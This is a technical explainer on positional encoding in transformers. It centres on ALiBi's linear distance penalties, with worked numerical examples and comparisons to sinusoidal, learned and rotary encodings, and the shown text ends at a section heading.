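# ALiBi and recency bias in positional encoding: how distance penalties in attention scores decide which tokens a transformer weights

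## How attention weighs tokens and why it needs information about position

ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases) is a method for giving a transformer information about word order. Transformers are the neural networks that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. Their central operation, attention, determines how much each word of a text counts when the network computes a representation of another word. Attention alone uses almost no information about where words are in the text, so transformers usually need a positional encoding, an added device that supplies the order.

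Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, proposed ALiBi as a way to give attention information about position. It lowers the attention score between two words by an amount that grows with the distance between them. This gives near words more weight than far ones, whatever the words are, a systematic preference called recency bias. ALiBi was meant to let developers train a model on short texts and run it on longer ones.

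### From scores to weights

A language model receives text as a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers learned for that token during training. The word "dog" enters with the same vector wherever it appears in the text.

Attention then moves information between tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes this operation using three more vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value. The network computes each one by multiplying the token's vector by a separate learned matrix. Roughly, the query represents what would be relevant to the token, the key represents what the token offers to others, and the value is the content passed along.

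To compute the output for one token, the network takes the dot product of that token's query with every key, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. It divides each dot product by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. The result is the attention score. A function called the softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of a whole text stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the calculation fits on one line:

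$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

This example uses the three tokens "dog bites man" and invented numbers. Each key has four entries, so the divisor is 2, and the query for "man" is (1, 2, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | e to the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| bites | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
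| man | (2, −1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

The softmax raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, here 11.11. "Dog" receives about two thirds of the weight. If the values are (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "bites" and (1, 1) for "man", the output for "man" is (0.755, 0.335).

The softmax weights sum to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would leave them unchanged. Each point of difference between two scores multiplies the ratio of their weights by e, or about 2.72. "Dog" leads "bites" by one point and therefore has 2.72 times its weight. Subtracting from one token's score lowers its weight relative to the other tokens by the same rule.

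Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer vectors tend to give larger scores. Large scores push nearly all the weight onto one token, and the softmax then passes back gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust parameters) too small to be of much use. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled attention did worse with long vectors.

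One run of this calculation, with its own three matrices, is an attention head. The original transformer ran eight heads side by side, each with keys of 64 entries, and joined their outputs into one vector of 512 entries. Vaswani and colleagues observed that different heads learn different tasks, some apparently related to the syntax of the sentence. After the heads, a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. The heads and this network together form a layer, and a transformer is a stack of layers. The original had six layers in its encoder and six in its decoder. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained for *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) had 24 layers of 32 heads. Stacking layers also lets information move in stages, for example from the first token to the fifth in one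 layer and from the fifth to the ninth in the next.

### The causal mask

A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. Transformers for text generation therefore apply a causal mask, which sets each token's scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, later tokens get no weight. In "dog bites man", the output for "dog" can draw only on "dog", the output for "bites" on "dog" and "bites", and the output for "man" on all three.

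The mask also makes training efficient. Because no position has access to later tokens, the network can make a prediction at every position in one pass, so a sequence of 1,024 tokens yields 1,024 predictions. A stack of layers with this mask is a decoder, the design behind the GPT models. An encoder, such as Google's BERT, has no causal mask, so each token can draw on the whole text.

### Why attention alone ignores order

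Without a mask, reversing the example to "man bites dog" leaves the three tokens with the same vectors, and therefore the same queries, keys and values. The query for "man" still gives a score of 2 with "dog", 1 with "bites" and 0 with itself, so the weights are the same and the output for "man" is again (0.755, 0.335). The network computes the same representation of the man in both sentences, although he is bitten in the first and does the biting in the second.

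The same holds for any text and any reordering. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a tutorial, sets out the proof in matrix form. Let $X$ be the matrix of token vectors, one row per token, and $P$ a matrix that shuffles the rows. Shuffling the input shuffles the queries, keys and values in the same way, to $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$. The table of scores $S$ becomes $PSP^{\top}$: the same numbers, with rows and columns rearranged. The softmax works on each row by itself, so the table of weights $A$ becomes $PAP^{\top}$. Multiplying by the shuffled values gives $PAP^{\top}PV$, and because $P^{\top}P$ undoes the shuffle, what remains is $PAV$, or

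$$\text{Attention}(PX) = P\,\text{Attention}(X)$$

Without positional encoding, shuffling an encoder's input tokens reorders its outputs in the same way but leaves them otherwise unchanged, a property called permutation equivariance. Adding layers does not help, because the feed-forward networks treat every position alike and each attention layer has the same symmetry. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) describes such an encoder as a bag-of-words model, meaning that it represents which words occur but not their order.

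The causal mask breaks the symmetry. The token "man" draws on all three tokens in "dog bites man", where it comes last, but only on itself in "man bites dog", where it comes first. Its weight on itself is then 1, and its output is (1, 1) instead of (0.755, 0.335). Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Transformer Dissection* that the mask makes attention sensitive to order. If the mask hides a token from a query, some reordering brings that token into view, which changes the sum that makes up the output. They note that earlier discussions of the problem had left out the mask.

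The mask provides rather coarse information about position, though. The last token of a text can attend to every token before it, so in a single layer the output for "bites" is the same after "dog man" as after "man dog". The outputs differ only from the second layer on, because the vector for "dog" then includes information from "man" if "man" came first. *Position Encoding in Transformers*, a survey by Li (2026), makes the related point that a mask gives the network a direction but no fine measure of distance.

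### Ways of supplying order

A positional encoding can be absolute, marking each token with its place in the text (first, second, 137th), or relative, using the distance between two tokens. It can be applied to the token vectors before the first layer, to the attention scores, or to the queries and keys used to compute those scores.

A network with **learned position vectors** keeps a table with one vector for each position and adds the matching vector to each token before the first layer. Training sets these vectors, as it does word vectors. GPT-3 works this way, so it can't take text with more tokens than its table has positions.

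**Sinusoidal vectors.** Vaswani and colleagues also added a vector to each token, but computed it from sine and cosine waves of many different wavelengths. Li compares the waves to clocks, where the fast ones distinguish neighbouring positions and the slow ones cover long stretches. The formula gives a vector for any position, and Vaswani and colleagues chose it partly because they hoped the model would handle sequences longer than those in training.

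The T5 model, introduced by Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, adds a learned bias directly to each attention score and leaves the token vectors alone. This bias is a number that depends on the head and on the distance between the two tokens, which the model sorts into 32 buckets. The buckets widen as the distance grows, and all distances beyond 128 tokens share one bucket.

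Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed rotary position embedding (RoPE) in *RoFormer*. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Moving both tokens ten places along rotates the query and the key by the same additional amount, so their dot product doesn't change. The score therefore depends on position only through the distance between the tokens, even though each rotation depends on a token's absolute position.

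ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, at a rate that differs between heads. It resembles T5's bias, except that the designers fix the values before training instead of having the network learn them.

**No explicit encoding.** A decoder can also do without any of these and rely on the causal mask, an arrangement called NoPE. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that such a model computes how many tokens precede each one. A head could do this simply by giving every available token the same score. The first token would then have weight 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second and 1/3 at the third, so its weight would indicate the position. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a decoder's first layer can recover absolute positions and that later layers can build relative ones from them, but the proof doesn't establish what a trained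 model does in practice.

### Perplexity, training length and the price of long texts

The usual yardstick for a language model is perplexity. The model reads a text it has not trained on and, at each position, gives some probability to the token that really comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

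Here $N$ is the number of predictions and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of the true token given all the tokens before it. Lower perplexity is better. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In base 2 the negative logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, their average is 2, and the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as for a model that spreads its probability evenly over four tokens at every step. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that the base of the logarithm makes no difference as long as the exponential uses the same base.

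Perplexity also depends on how the text is split into windows, so two perplexities are comparable only if they were measured with comparable windows. A common procedure splits a long document into separate windows, which leaves the first tokens of each window with hardly any context. Press and colleagues calculate that in a window of $L$ tokens, a prediction has on average $(L+1)/2$ tokens to draw on. Overlapping windows give predictions more context, and according to Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the smaller the step from one window to the next, the better the reported perplexity typically is.

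The training length, $L$, is the number of tokens in the sequences a model trains on. Length generalisation, which some papers, including Press and colleagues', call extrapolation, means performing well on longer sequences. Most of a transformer can process sequences of any length, because the matrices that produce queries, keys and values apply to one token at a time, and the softmax accepts any number of scores. But sequences longer than $L$ contain positions and distances that never occurred in training. Researchers have measured performance on these sequences in several ways. Press and colleagues track perplexity, while Kazemnejad and colleagues train models on short instances of tasks such as copying and addition, then count how many longer instances the models answer exactly right.

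Length generalisation is of interest largely because attention over long texts takes so much computation. Attention compares every token's query with every token's key, so a text of $n$ tokens requires $n^2$ scores. Vaswani and colleagues give the work in an attention layer as on the order of $n^2 \cdot d$, where $d$ is the size of the token vectors. Going from 1,024 tokens to 2,048 raises the number of scores per head from about 1 million to about 4.2 million. The causal mask discards nearly half of these scores, but the number that remain still grows quadratically. For a training corpus of fixed size, doubling the sequence length only doubles the total attention work, because there are half as many sequences. The work in the feed-forward networks stays the same, because they process each token separately.

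Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that the number of training examples also drops sharply as length increases, particularly in the collections of instructions and answers that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. A model that generalises to longer texts than it was trained on spares its developers both problems during training, but it still has to compute the extra scores whenever it processes a long text.

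## The ALiBi penalty, step by step

ALiBi changes one step of the attention calculation and uses no position vectors anywhere in the network. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, where $j$ is no later than $i$, Press and colleagues compute the attention score as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} - m\,(i-j)$$

The first term, the scaled dot product, depends on what the tokens are and is called the "content score" here. The second term is the distance penalty, which is 0 for the current token, $m$ for the token before it, $2m$ for the one before that, and so on. The slope $m$ is a positive number that differs between heads and stays fixed throughout training. Only the dot product is divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so a slope of 1/2 lowers the score by 1/2 for each token of distance, whatever the dimension of the keys. After the subtraction, the softmax and the weighted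 sum of values work as before.

The table applies a steep slope and a gentle one to the query for "man" in "dog bites man".

| Token | Distance | Content score | Weight without penalty | Score at m = 1/2 | Weight at m = 1/2 | Weight at m = 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.506 | 0.664 |
| bites | 1 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.245 |
| man | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.186 | 0.091 |

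At a slope of 1/2, "dog" still gets the most weight, but its share drops from two thirds to half, and the share for "man" doubles. At a slope of 1/256, the weights barely change over so short a distance.

The penalty also lets a single layer distinguish "dog man bites" from "man dog bites", which the causal mask alone does not. If all content scores are equal and the slope is 1/2, the query for "bites" puts 0.506 of its weight on itself, 0.307 on the token before it and 0.186 on the first token. With the values from the earlier example, the output is (0.494, 0.814) after "dog man" and (0.494, 0.693) after "man dog".

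ALiBi applies the penalty in every layer, and only to the attention scores, not the values. T5's bias and RoPE share both properties. Press and colleagues suspect that keeping position out of the values helps a model handle longer texts, but they did not test this separately.

### The slopes

For a model with $n$ heads per layer, the slope of head number $h$ is

$$m_h = 2^{-8h/n}, \qquad h = 1, 2, \dots, n$$

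Eight heads get the slopes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. Sixteen heads get those eight plus eight more interleaved with them, starting at about 0.71. The gentlest slope is 1/256 however many heads there are. Extra heads fill the range more densely and push the steepest slope towards 1, so a model with 64 heads starts at about 0.92. Every layer uses the same set.

The formula gives evenly spaced exponents for any $n$, but the original code applies it only when $n$ is a power of 2. For other head counts, the code Press posted on GitHub in *Modifying ALiBi for Encoder-Attention or Cross-Attention* takes the slopes for the next lower power of 2 and fills the remaining places with every second slope from the list for twice that number. A model with 12 heads therefore has the eight standard slopes plus four in the steeper half of the range (0.71, 0.35, 0.18 and 0.09).

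The rule doesn't use the training length. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, list ALiBi models with training lengths from 128 to 65,536 tokens. All of them use the default slopes except possibly BloombergGPT, which has no published slopes but probably uses the defaults too. The 8 in the exponent can be changed, and Keras' *AlibiBias layer*, a ready-made software component, offers it as a setting. Raising it to 10 would lower the gentlest slope to 1/1,024.

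Press and colleagues chose the slopes by testing about ten sets by hand on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They concluded that the best slopes lie between 0 and 1 and are more closely spaced near 0. The exact choice did not seem to matter much. Slopes drawn at random from an exponential distribution sometimes worked well, though results varied a lot between draws. The chosen set also worked unchanged on a collection of books and on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Press and colleagues compare the slopes to the wavelengths of sinusoidal vectors, which Vaswani and colleagues set once and others reused.

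ALiBi's developers first tried letting the network learn the slopes. That slowed training by 3% and did not give strong results on texts longer than the training length. The paper doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that training rewards only predictions within the training length, so it doesn't tune the slopes for longer texts. Schröder and colleagues say the standard recipe for the slopes never had a theoretical motivation, though it was a strong baseline in their experiments.

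### Folding the penalty into the mask

In practice the causal mask is a table of numbers that a decoder adds to its attention scores, and Press and colleagues write the penalties into that table. For four tokens and a slope of 1/2 it becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\infty & -\infty & -\infty \\ -0.5 & 0 & -\infty & -\infty \\ -1 & -0.5 & 0 & -\infty \\ -1.5 & -1 & -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row belongs to a query and each column to a key. The project's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, describes three edits to an existing transformer: deleting the position vectors, building the table of penalties, and adding it to the mask. A fourth edit, moving the mask computation out of the loop over layers, makes the network slightly faster.

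ALiBi introduces no new operations, because the network already adds the mask. It does use more memory, since each head needs its own table instead of sharing one. In Press and colleagues' experiments, this took up to 100 megabytes. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, their ALiBi model trained at 25,800 words per second, compared with 26,000 for sinusoidal vectors, 17,700 for RoPE and 13,000 for T5's bias. The RoPE and T5 figures depend heavily on the software. Press and colleagues later learned that a better implementation would have made RoPE only 2% slower than sinusoidal vectors, and they cite a measurement on other hardware in which T5's bias was only 8.7% slower.

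Many implementations add the penalty in a simpler form. Adding a constant to every score in a row does not change the softmax output, so one can add $m \cdot i$ to every score in row $i$. This turns the penalty $-m(i-j)$ into $+mj$, a bonus that depends only on the key's position. For the query "man" at a slope of 1/2, counting positions from zero, the bonuses are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the scores become 2, 1.5 and 1. These are the earlier scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 with 1 added to each, so the weights are identical. This form needs only one row of biases per head and still expresses relative distance. According to Schröder and colleagues, the BLOOM and Falcon language models use it.

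### A linear penalty makes weight decay exponentially

Write $a$ for the content score and $d$ for the distance $i-j$. Before the softmax divides by the total, a token's weight, called its unnormalised weight, is

$$e^{a - md} = e^{a} \cdot e^{-md}$$

Subtracting $md$ from the score multiplies the unnormalised weight by $e^{-md}$. Each further token of distance multiplies the weight by $e^{-m}$, which is 0.61 at a slope of 1/2 and 0.996 at 1/256, so a linear penalty on the score produces exponential decay in the weight. In *Selective Rotary Position Embedding*, Movahedi, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) write ALiBi this way, as a constant raised to the power of the distance, and relate it to the forget gates of recurrent networks, which fade older information step by step.

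To see what the penalty does by itself, suppose every token has the same content score and the text is very long. The unnormalised weights form a geometric series, and the last $k$ tokens, counting the current one, hold a share of

$$\frac{\sum_{d=0}^{k-1} e^{-md}}{\sum_{d=0}^{\infty} e^{-md}} = \frac{(1-e^{-mk})/(1-e^{-m})}{1/(1-e^{-m})} = 1 - e^{-mk}$$

Setting the decay factor $e^{-md}$ to one half gives a half-life of $\ln 2 / m$ tokens, the distance over which the penalty halves a token's unnormalised weight. Setting the share to 0.9 gives $k = \ln 10 / m$, the number of recent tokens that hold 90% of the weight. The table's last column gives the size of the penalty 1,000 tokens back.

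| Slope | Factor per token | Half-life (tokens) | Tokens holding 90% of the weight | Penalty at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 1.4 | 5 | 500 |
| 1/4 | 0.779 | 2.8 | 10 | 250 |
| 1/8 | 0.882 | 5.5 | 19 | 125 |
| 1/16 | 0.939 | 11 | 37 | 62.5 |
| 1/32 | 0.969 | 22 | 74 | 31.3 |
| 1/64 | 0.984 | 44 | 148 | 15.6 |
| 1/128 | 0.992 | 89 | 295 | 7.8 |
| 1/256 | 0.996 | 177 | 590 | 3.9 |

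At the steepest slope, the current token alone holds 39% of the weight. At the gentlest it holds 0.4%.

These shares assume a text much longer than the head's range. In a text of 100 tokens, the head with the weakest penalty subtracts at most 0.39 from any score, so even the first token keeps 68% of the unnormalised weight it would have without the penalty. The head is then close to attention with no positional encoding. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same head multiplies the first token's unnormalised weight by about $10^{-17}$.

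### When content outweighs distance

Content scores differ in practice, so a distant token can still get more weight than a nearby one if it matches the query well enough. To get the same weight as the current token, a token $d$ places back needs a content score higher by exactly $md$. At 1,000 tokens back, that difference is 3.9 points when the slope $m$ is 1/256 and 500 points when it is 1/2.

In a head with 64-dimensional keys, the network divides the dot product by 8, so a lead of 3.9 in the score requires a dot product about 31 higher. A trained head can easily produce that difference. If queries and keys had random entries with variance 1, content scores would have a standard deviation of 1, and a trained head can learn much stronger matches than random ones. A lead of 500 requires a dot product 4,000 higher, which is unrealistic.

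A tie with one token is a modest goal, though, because the distant token also competes with everything in between. Suppose the 1,000 more recent tokens all have a content score of 0, and the distant token is to hold half the total weight. Its unnormalised weight must equal the sum of theirs:

$$e^{a - 1000m} = \sum_{d=0}^{999} e^{-md}$$

At a slope of 1/256, the smallest of any head, the sum is about 251 and the required content score is $3.9 + \ln 251 \approx 9.4$. Without a penalty, all 1,000 competitors keep their full weight, and the required score is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. The penalty raises the required score by only about 2.5 at this distance because it also weakens most of the competitors. At a slope of 1/2, the required score is about 501.

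Each extra point of content score offsets $1/m$ tokens of distance, or 256 tokens in the gentlest head and 2 in the steepest. This is why Schröder and colleagues find that real content scores shift the reach of gentle heads most. The table's figures of 5 and 590 tokens describe the bias alone. The 5-token figure is a fair guide to what the steepest head can use in practice, but the gentlest head may reach well beyond 590 tokens for a strong match, or concentrate on a few words nearby.

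### Several ranges in one layer

If every head used the same slope, the model would have to choose between precise information about nearby word order and access to distant tokens. With a steep slope, a head's output changes noticeably when two neighbouring words swap places, but it contains almost nothing from the previous paragraph. A gentle slope keeps the previous paragraph available but barely distinguishes the last word from the one before it.

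ALiBi gives each head its own slope, which avoids having to choose a single one. In a layer with eight heads, the half-lives double from one head to the next, from 1.4 tokens to 177. The next layer therefore receives one summary dominated by the last few words and others that cover a sentence, a paragraph or a page. Because of this geometric spacing, four of the eight heads have half-lives of 11 tokens or less, the range where word order matters most for grammar.

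Schröder and colleagues found some evidence that a model needs both its steepest and its gentlest heads. When they disabled either group in a trained model, it lost nearly all its ability to find a stated fact in a long text. The model had only 148 million parameters, so the roles of these heads might differ in a larger one.

Wolfson and Wagner (2026), in *Positional LSH*, give another way to picture a head's range, as an average over many hard windows. Cut the text into consecutive blocks of equal length $b$, starting at a random point, and let each token attend only within its block, with no penalty. Two tokens at distance $d$ share a block with probability $1 - d/b$ if $b$ is larger than $d$, and never otherwise. Now draw $b$ itself at random from a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, with density $m^2 b\,e^{-mb}$. Averaged over all block lengths, the probability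 of sharing a block is

$$\int_d^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{d}{b}\right) m^2 b\,e^{-mb}\,db = e^{-md}$$

This is exactly ALiBi's decay factor. The blocks average $2/m$ tokens, which is 4 at a slope of 1/2 and 512 at a slope of 1/256. So an ALiBi head behaves like a blend of short-range and longer-range windows, if the averaging happens before the softmax divides by the total.

The result can also be used to reduce computation. Ordinary ALiBi computes a score for every pair of tokens, including pairs whose weight the penalty then reduces to almost zero, or to exactly zero in computer arithmetic. Wolfson and Wagner replace the full table of scores with a limited number of random block patterns, each of which requires only short-range attention. For a fixed slope and accuracy, the amount of computation grows nearly in proportion to the length of the text instead of with its square.

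### Other ways to bias attention by distance

Press and colleagues name two distance biases besides ALiBi, both from 2021. TISA (translation-invariant self-attention), by Ulme Wennberg and Gustav Eje Henter, also adds a function of distance to each score. The function is a sum of bell-shaped curves with learned parameters, so a head could learn to favour tokens at some middle distance, whereas an ALiBi penalty can only grow with distance. The Distance-Aware Transformer, or DA-Transformer, by Chuhan Wu and colleagues, multiplies the scores by a function of distance with one learned parameter per head. Both teams reported results on text classification, and according to Press and colleagues, the TISA paper did not examine texts longer than those in training.

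Press and colleagues also tried multiplication and found that it did worse than addition. They do not say why, but a possible reason is that with multiplication, the effect of distance depends on the sign of the content score. Halving a score of 2 lowers it to 1, halving a score of −2 raises it to −1, and halving a score of 0 leaves it unchanged. Subtraction lowers all scores at a given distance by the same amount.

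According to the README reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, Press also tried a penalty that grows exponentially with distance, along with a few other curves, but found that a linear penalty worked best. The README gives no figures for these trials. Because the softmax already turns a linear penalty into exponential decay, an exponentially growing penalty would make weights shrink much faster, almost like a hard cutoff. Later designs with logarithmic penalties have slower decay.

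### Penalties in both directions

The usual ALiBi code doesn't work in an encoder, where tokens also attend to later tokens. Its table is correct only for the current token and earlier ones, and the shortcut $+mj$ would give later tokens a growing bonus instead of a penalty. On GitHub, ofirpress proposed three alternatives.

The simplest ALiBi penalty for an encoder is symmetric. It subtracts $m\,|i-j|$ from the attention score, so a token five places ahead gets the same penalty as one five places behind, and the encoder can't distinguish left from right by the penalty alone. If "dog bites man" is reversed, "man" is still two places from "dog" and one from "bites", so a symmetric encoder computes the same representation of "man" in both sentences. In practice, a marker at the start of the text, such as the one BERT uses, keeps the two representations from being identical, because reversing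 the words changes their distances to the marker.

The second option lets half of the heads attend only to earlier tokens and the other half only to later tokens, with the same slopes on each side. The third lets every head attend in both directions but uses different slopes, fixed or learned, for earlier and later tokens. Press noted that he had not fully tested the code for these two options. For encoder-decoder models, he recommended using no positional information in the cross-attention between decoder and encoder, as in T5.

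ICLR Blogposts' *Masked Language Model with ALiBi and CLAP head* points out a drawback in each of the two nonsymmetric options. Restricting heads to one side wastes about half of the attention computation, and unequal slopes can still produce ties. If the slope for earlier tokens is twice that for later ones, a token one place back gets the same penalty as a token two places ahead. The post proposes a fourth version that reduces the distance to each later token by half a step. Later tokens are then penalized for distances of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, and earlier tokens for 1, 2, 3 and so on, so no two tokens get the same penalty.

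The results for encoders were mixed. On WikiText-103, the shifted and symmetric versions performed almost identically. On 2,048-token sequences from the Pile, a much larger text collection, a 125-million-parameter encoder with shifted ALiBi matched one with learned position vectors, with perplexities of 2.93 and 2.94. These figures are for filling in hidden words, so they can't be compared with those for next-token prediction. At 355 million parameters, ALiBi did worse, with a perplexity of 2.65 against 2.55. It also lowered accuracy on three tasks in the GLUE language-understanding benchmark, including CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical.

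The post suggests that ALiBi suits decoders better because the causal mask itself supplies order information. That fits the reversal problem, but symmetry cannot be the whole explanation, because the weaker results came from the shifted version, which does distinguish left from right. MosaicBERT, an encoder with the symmetric penalty, outperformed a BERT baseline under a limited training budget. It was trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which ICLR Blogposts suggests may have kept it below the lengths at which ALiBi encoders start to perform worse.

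## Whether learned, sinusoidal and rotary encodings favour near tokens

ALiBi builds a preference for near tokens into every head, and training can't remove it. With learned vectors, sinusoidal vectors and RoPE, the preference depends more on training. A model that uses them may well learn from its training text to favour near tokens, since the last few words are usually a good guide to the next one, and the preference can differ from head to head.

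### Learned position vectors

Learned position vectors are added only before the first layer, so later layers get position information only through earlier ones. The vectors for neighbouring positions, such as 7 and 8, start out as unrelated random numbers, so any preference for near tokens has to develop during training.

A developer could add rows to the table for positions beyond the training length, but training would never adjust them. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained a model with one layer and one head on random sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. When the target was one place back, the version with learned vectors was always right within the training range but right only about 7% of the time beyond it, compared with 5% for guessing. The RoPE version's accuracy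 fell from 100% at 12 tokens to 83% at 48. Its highest attention weight stayed on the correct token, but that weight shrank as more tokens shared the softmax.

The extra vectors are not used in any training prediction, so their gradient is zero. They keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training includes weight decay. The head still favours a fixed position inside the first 16, although the target has moved. Singh and colleagues tried stretching the trained table over the longer range, reusing its last vector, and rescaling the position numbers, but accuracy stayed at chance each time.

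### The sinusoidal product

Sinusoidal vectors also enter the model before the first layer. For a vector with $D$ entries, the frequencies are $\omega_t = 10000^{-2t/D}$ for $t$ from 0 to $D/2-1$. The vector $p_n$ for position $n$ contains the pair $\sin(n\omega_t)$, $\cos(n\omega_t)$ for each frequency.

Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, expand the score between two tokens that carry such vectors. Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the token vectors and $M$ the combined effect of the query and key matrices. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is

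$$(x_i+p_i)^{\top}M(x_j+p_j)=x_i^{\top}Mx_j+x_i^{\top}Mp_j+p_i^{\top}Mx_j+p_i^{\top}Mp_j$$

The term $x_i^{\top}Mx_j$ compares the content of the two tokens. The two mixed terms pair the content of one token with the absolute position of the other, so a head could, for instance, learn to make every question mark attend to the start of the text. The remaining term, $p_i^{\top}Mp_j$, depends only on the two positions.

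If $M$ were the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this last term would be the plain dot product of the position vectors. Since $\sin a \sin b + \cos a \cos b = \cos(a-b)$, it reduces to a function of distance:

$$p_i^{\top}p_j=\sum_{t=0}^{D/2-1}\cos\big((i-j)\,\omega_t\big)$$

Every cosine equals 1 at distance zero and none can exceed 1, so the sum is highest for the current token. It doesn't fall steadily from there. Vectors with four entries have the frequencies 1 and 0.01, which give these sums:

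| Distance | Cosine at frequency 1 | Cosine at frequency 0.01 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 1.40 |
| 314 | 0.99 | −1.00 | −0.01 |

A token six places back scores almost as high as the current one, and far higher than a token three places back. The fast wave peaks about every six tokens, and the slow wave gradually lowers those peaks over about the first 300 tokens.

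With more frequencies, the peaks of different waves rarely coincide, so the curve becomes smoother. For the 512-entry vectors of the original transformer, the average cosine is roughly 0.7 at a distance of 10 tokens, 0.4 at 100 and 0.2 at 1,000. It drops by about a quarter of its maximum for every tenfold increase in distance. Over long distances, this is much slower than the growth of ALiBi's linear penalty. Chi and colleagues later built an encoding called Sandwich from the dot product of these vectors alone.

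In a real model, however, $M$ is not the identity. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) points out that the query and key matrices destroy the simple dependence on distance, since they can rescale, shift or mix the waves. If $M$ shifts each wave by the angle it covers in three tokens, the term becomes a sum of $\cos((i-j-3)\,\omega_t)$. In the four-entry example, a token three places back then scores 2.00 and the current token 0.01. If $M$ mixes waves of different frequencies, the term also depends on absolute positions. Sinusoidal vectors therefore make it easy for a head to learn a preference for near tokens, but they don't impose one.

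### RoPE's rotation and the argument for decay

RoPE uses the same set of frequencies, with $D$ equal to the key dimension $d_k$, but applies them to the queries and keys in every layer. At position $n$, it rotates pair $t$ of a query or key by the angle $n\omega_t$. Write $|q_t|$ and $|k_t|$ for the lengths of the two pairs and $\phi_t$ for the angle from the key's pair to the query's pair before rotation. The attention score is then

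$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{t=0}^{d_k/2-1}|q_t|\,|k_t|\cos\big((i-j)\,\omega_t+\phi_t\big)$$

Unlike the sinusoidal score, the rotary score contains no absolute positions, whatever matrices the model learns. The tokens' content determines the length and starting angle of each pair of coordinates, and the distance between the tokens determines how far each pair turns. If the query and key are identical and all pairs have the same length, the score equals the sinusoidal product multiplied by a constant.

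Su and colleagues, who designed RoPE, argued that its scores decay over long distances and considered this desirable, since distant tokens should be less closely connected. They treated each pair as a complex number and let $h_t$ be the product of the query's pair and the key's (conjugated) pair, with a zero added after the last one. Rearranging the sum gives an upper limit on its size at distance $d$:

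$$\sqrt{d_k}\,|s_{ij}|\;\le\;\max_t|h_{t+1}-h_t|\;\sum_{t=1}^{d_k/2}A_t(d)$$

Here $A_t(d)$ is the length of the sum of $t$ unit vectors at the angles $d\omega_0, d\omega_1, \dots, d\omega_{t-1}$. At distance zero the vectors all point the same way, so their sum has length $t$. As distance grows, their directions spread out and they partly cancel. Su and colleagues plotted the average of these lengths and found that it falls, with some ripples, over the first 250 tokens.

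A falling upper limit doesn't mean that scores fall. The inequality limits only the magnitude of a score, so a score that rises from −5 towards 0 also satisfies it. The limit is also very loose. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) calculates that the sum of the $A_t$ is at least $d_k$ and often much larger. The paper also replaces the largest difference between neighbouring products with twice the largest product. In that form, the limit is at least four times the score that would result if every pair had the largest product and every cosine were 1, so it excludes no possible score.

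### Where the peak can fall

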